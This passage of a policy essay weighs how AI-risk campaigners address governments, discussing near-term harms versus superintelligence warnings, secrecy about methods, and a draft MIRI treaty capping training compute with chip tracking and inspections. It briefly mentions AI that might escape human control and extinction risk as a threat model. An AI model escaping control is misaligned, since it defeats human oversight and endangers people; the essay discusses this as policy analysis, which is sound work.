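O'Shaughnessy argues for concentrating on smaller harms, because politicians have limited attention and companies benefit when that attention goes to machines that don't exist yet. He points out that the voluntary commitments AI companies gave the White House in 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then available, so they largely left out the faults of products already on sale. He also notes that Altman, testifying to Congress that year, proposed licences that were "not for what these models are capable of today".

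Some of his other arguments are out of date. He thought superintelligence was speculative and progress might stall for lack of data, money or new ideas, but AI companies now use their models to build the next ones. His point about political attention doesn't depend on those doubts, and the commitments of 2023 illustrate it well.

The objection about honesty applies to someone who is deeply worried about extinction but campaigns about the water that data centres use, not to O'Shaughnessy, who thought the smaller harms mattered more. A speaker can also discuss both honestly. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, then discussed AI that might escape human control. The attacks were a real problem, and they made his larger warning easier to believe.

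Keeping quiet about superintelligence made the most sense when few officials had heard of it. A warning then might have created an attention hazard, as American talk of anthrax perhaps did for al-Qaeda. That reason for silence largely no longer applies in Washington. The US government officially calls the technology "Super Intelligence", so it already knows the technology is powerful, but it may still learn from campaigners that nobody knows how to control it. In the earlier model, learning this lowers p, the builder's chance of keeping control, and so weakens the case for building. Campaigners should still be careful about whether they stress the power or the danger when they speak to a government that has considered neither.

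Discretion about methods is easier to defend. A researcher can say openly that AI may kill everyone and still refuse to publish a technique that would speed up its development. But secrecy has a drawback here too. The MP Liam Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI in its work. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but legislators who can't see the evidence have to take the warning on trust.

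### What a ban offers a government that wants to win

A government tempted to race to build advanced AI needs a better alternative as well as a warning. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is an attempt to provide one. The drafters admit that America would give up its lead in AI, that inspectors might learn sensitive secrets, and that industry and financial markets would suffer, but they believe racing would be worse.

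They also accept much of what advocates of racing say about rivals. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, developers in some other country would probably reach the same point a couple of years later. So they don't ask any government to stop by itself. The United States and China would lead a coalition, attract other countries with security and access to AI infrastructure, and pressure those that refused, for example with economic sanctions.

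The treaty would limit how much computation developers could use to train a model, measured in total arithmetic operations:

| Operations used in training | Rule under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the maximum, and it was well behind the best models by 2026. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one with that much computation. Because better methods can get more from the same computation, the treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training.

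To enforce the limits, the coalition would track new AI chips from the factory and look for existing ones through supply records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored building. America and China could each run their own checks, so neither would have to rely on the other's word or on an international agency.

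A government that wants to win the race would therefore lose its chance to do so but gain good evidence that its rival had stopped too. It would find this exchange more attractive the more dangerous it thinks building advanced AI would be.

The drafters argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be unacceptable. They note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. A government that wants to race is most likely to disagree with them on this point. By the earlier calculation, a 10% risk is a reason to hold back only if extinction is more than nine times as bad as victory is good. Most people would surely agree that it is, but a leader who has promised to win may prefer not to make the comparison.

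For such leaders, the drafters also list dangers that exist even if the AI obeys. A race could provoke a first strike, put huge numbers of people out of work, help terrorists make biological weapons or give a police state permanent power. A government that trusts its engineers completely might still want to avoid some of these dangers, and it would also get a guarantee against a Chinese superintelligence.

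The drafters concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet, and propose building up to it in stages. A government could start by locating the world's AI chips. It would need that information to enforce a ban, but the same information would also help it win a race, so a rival might reasonably ask for inspections of its own before believing that the purpose was restraint.
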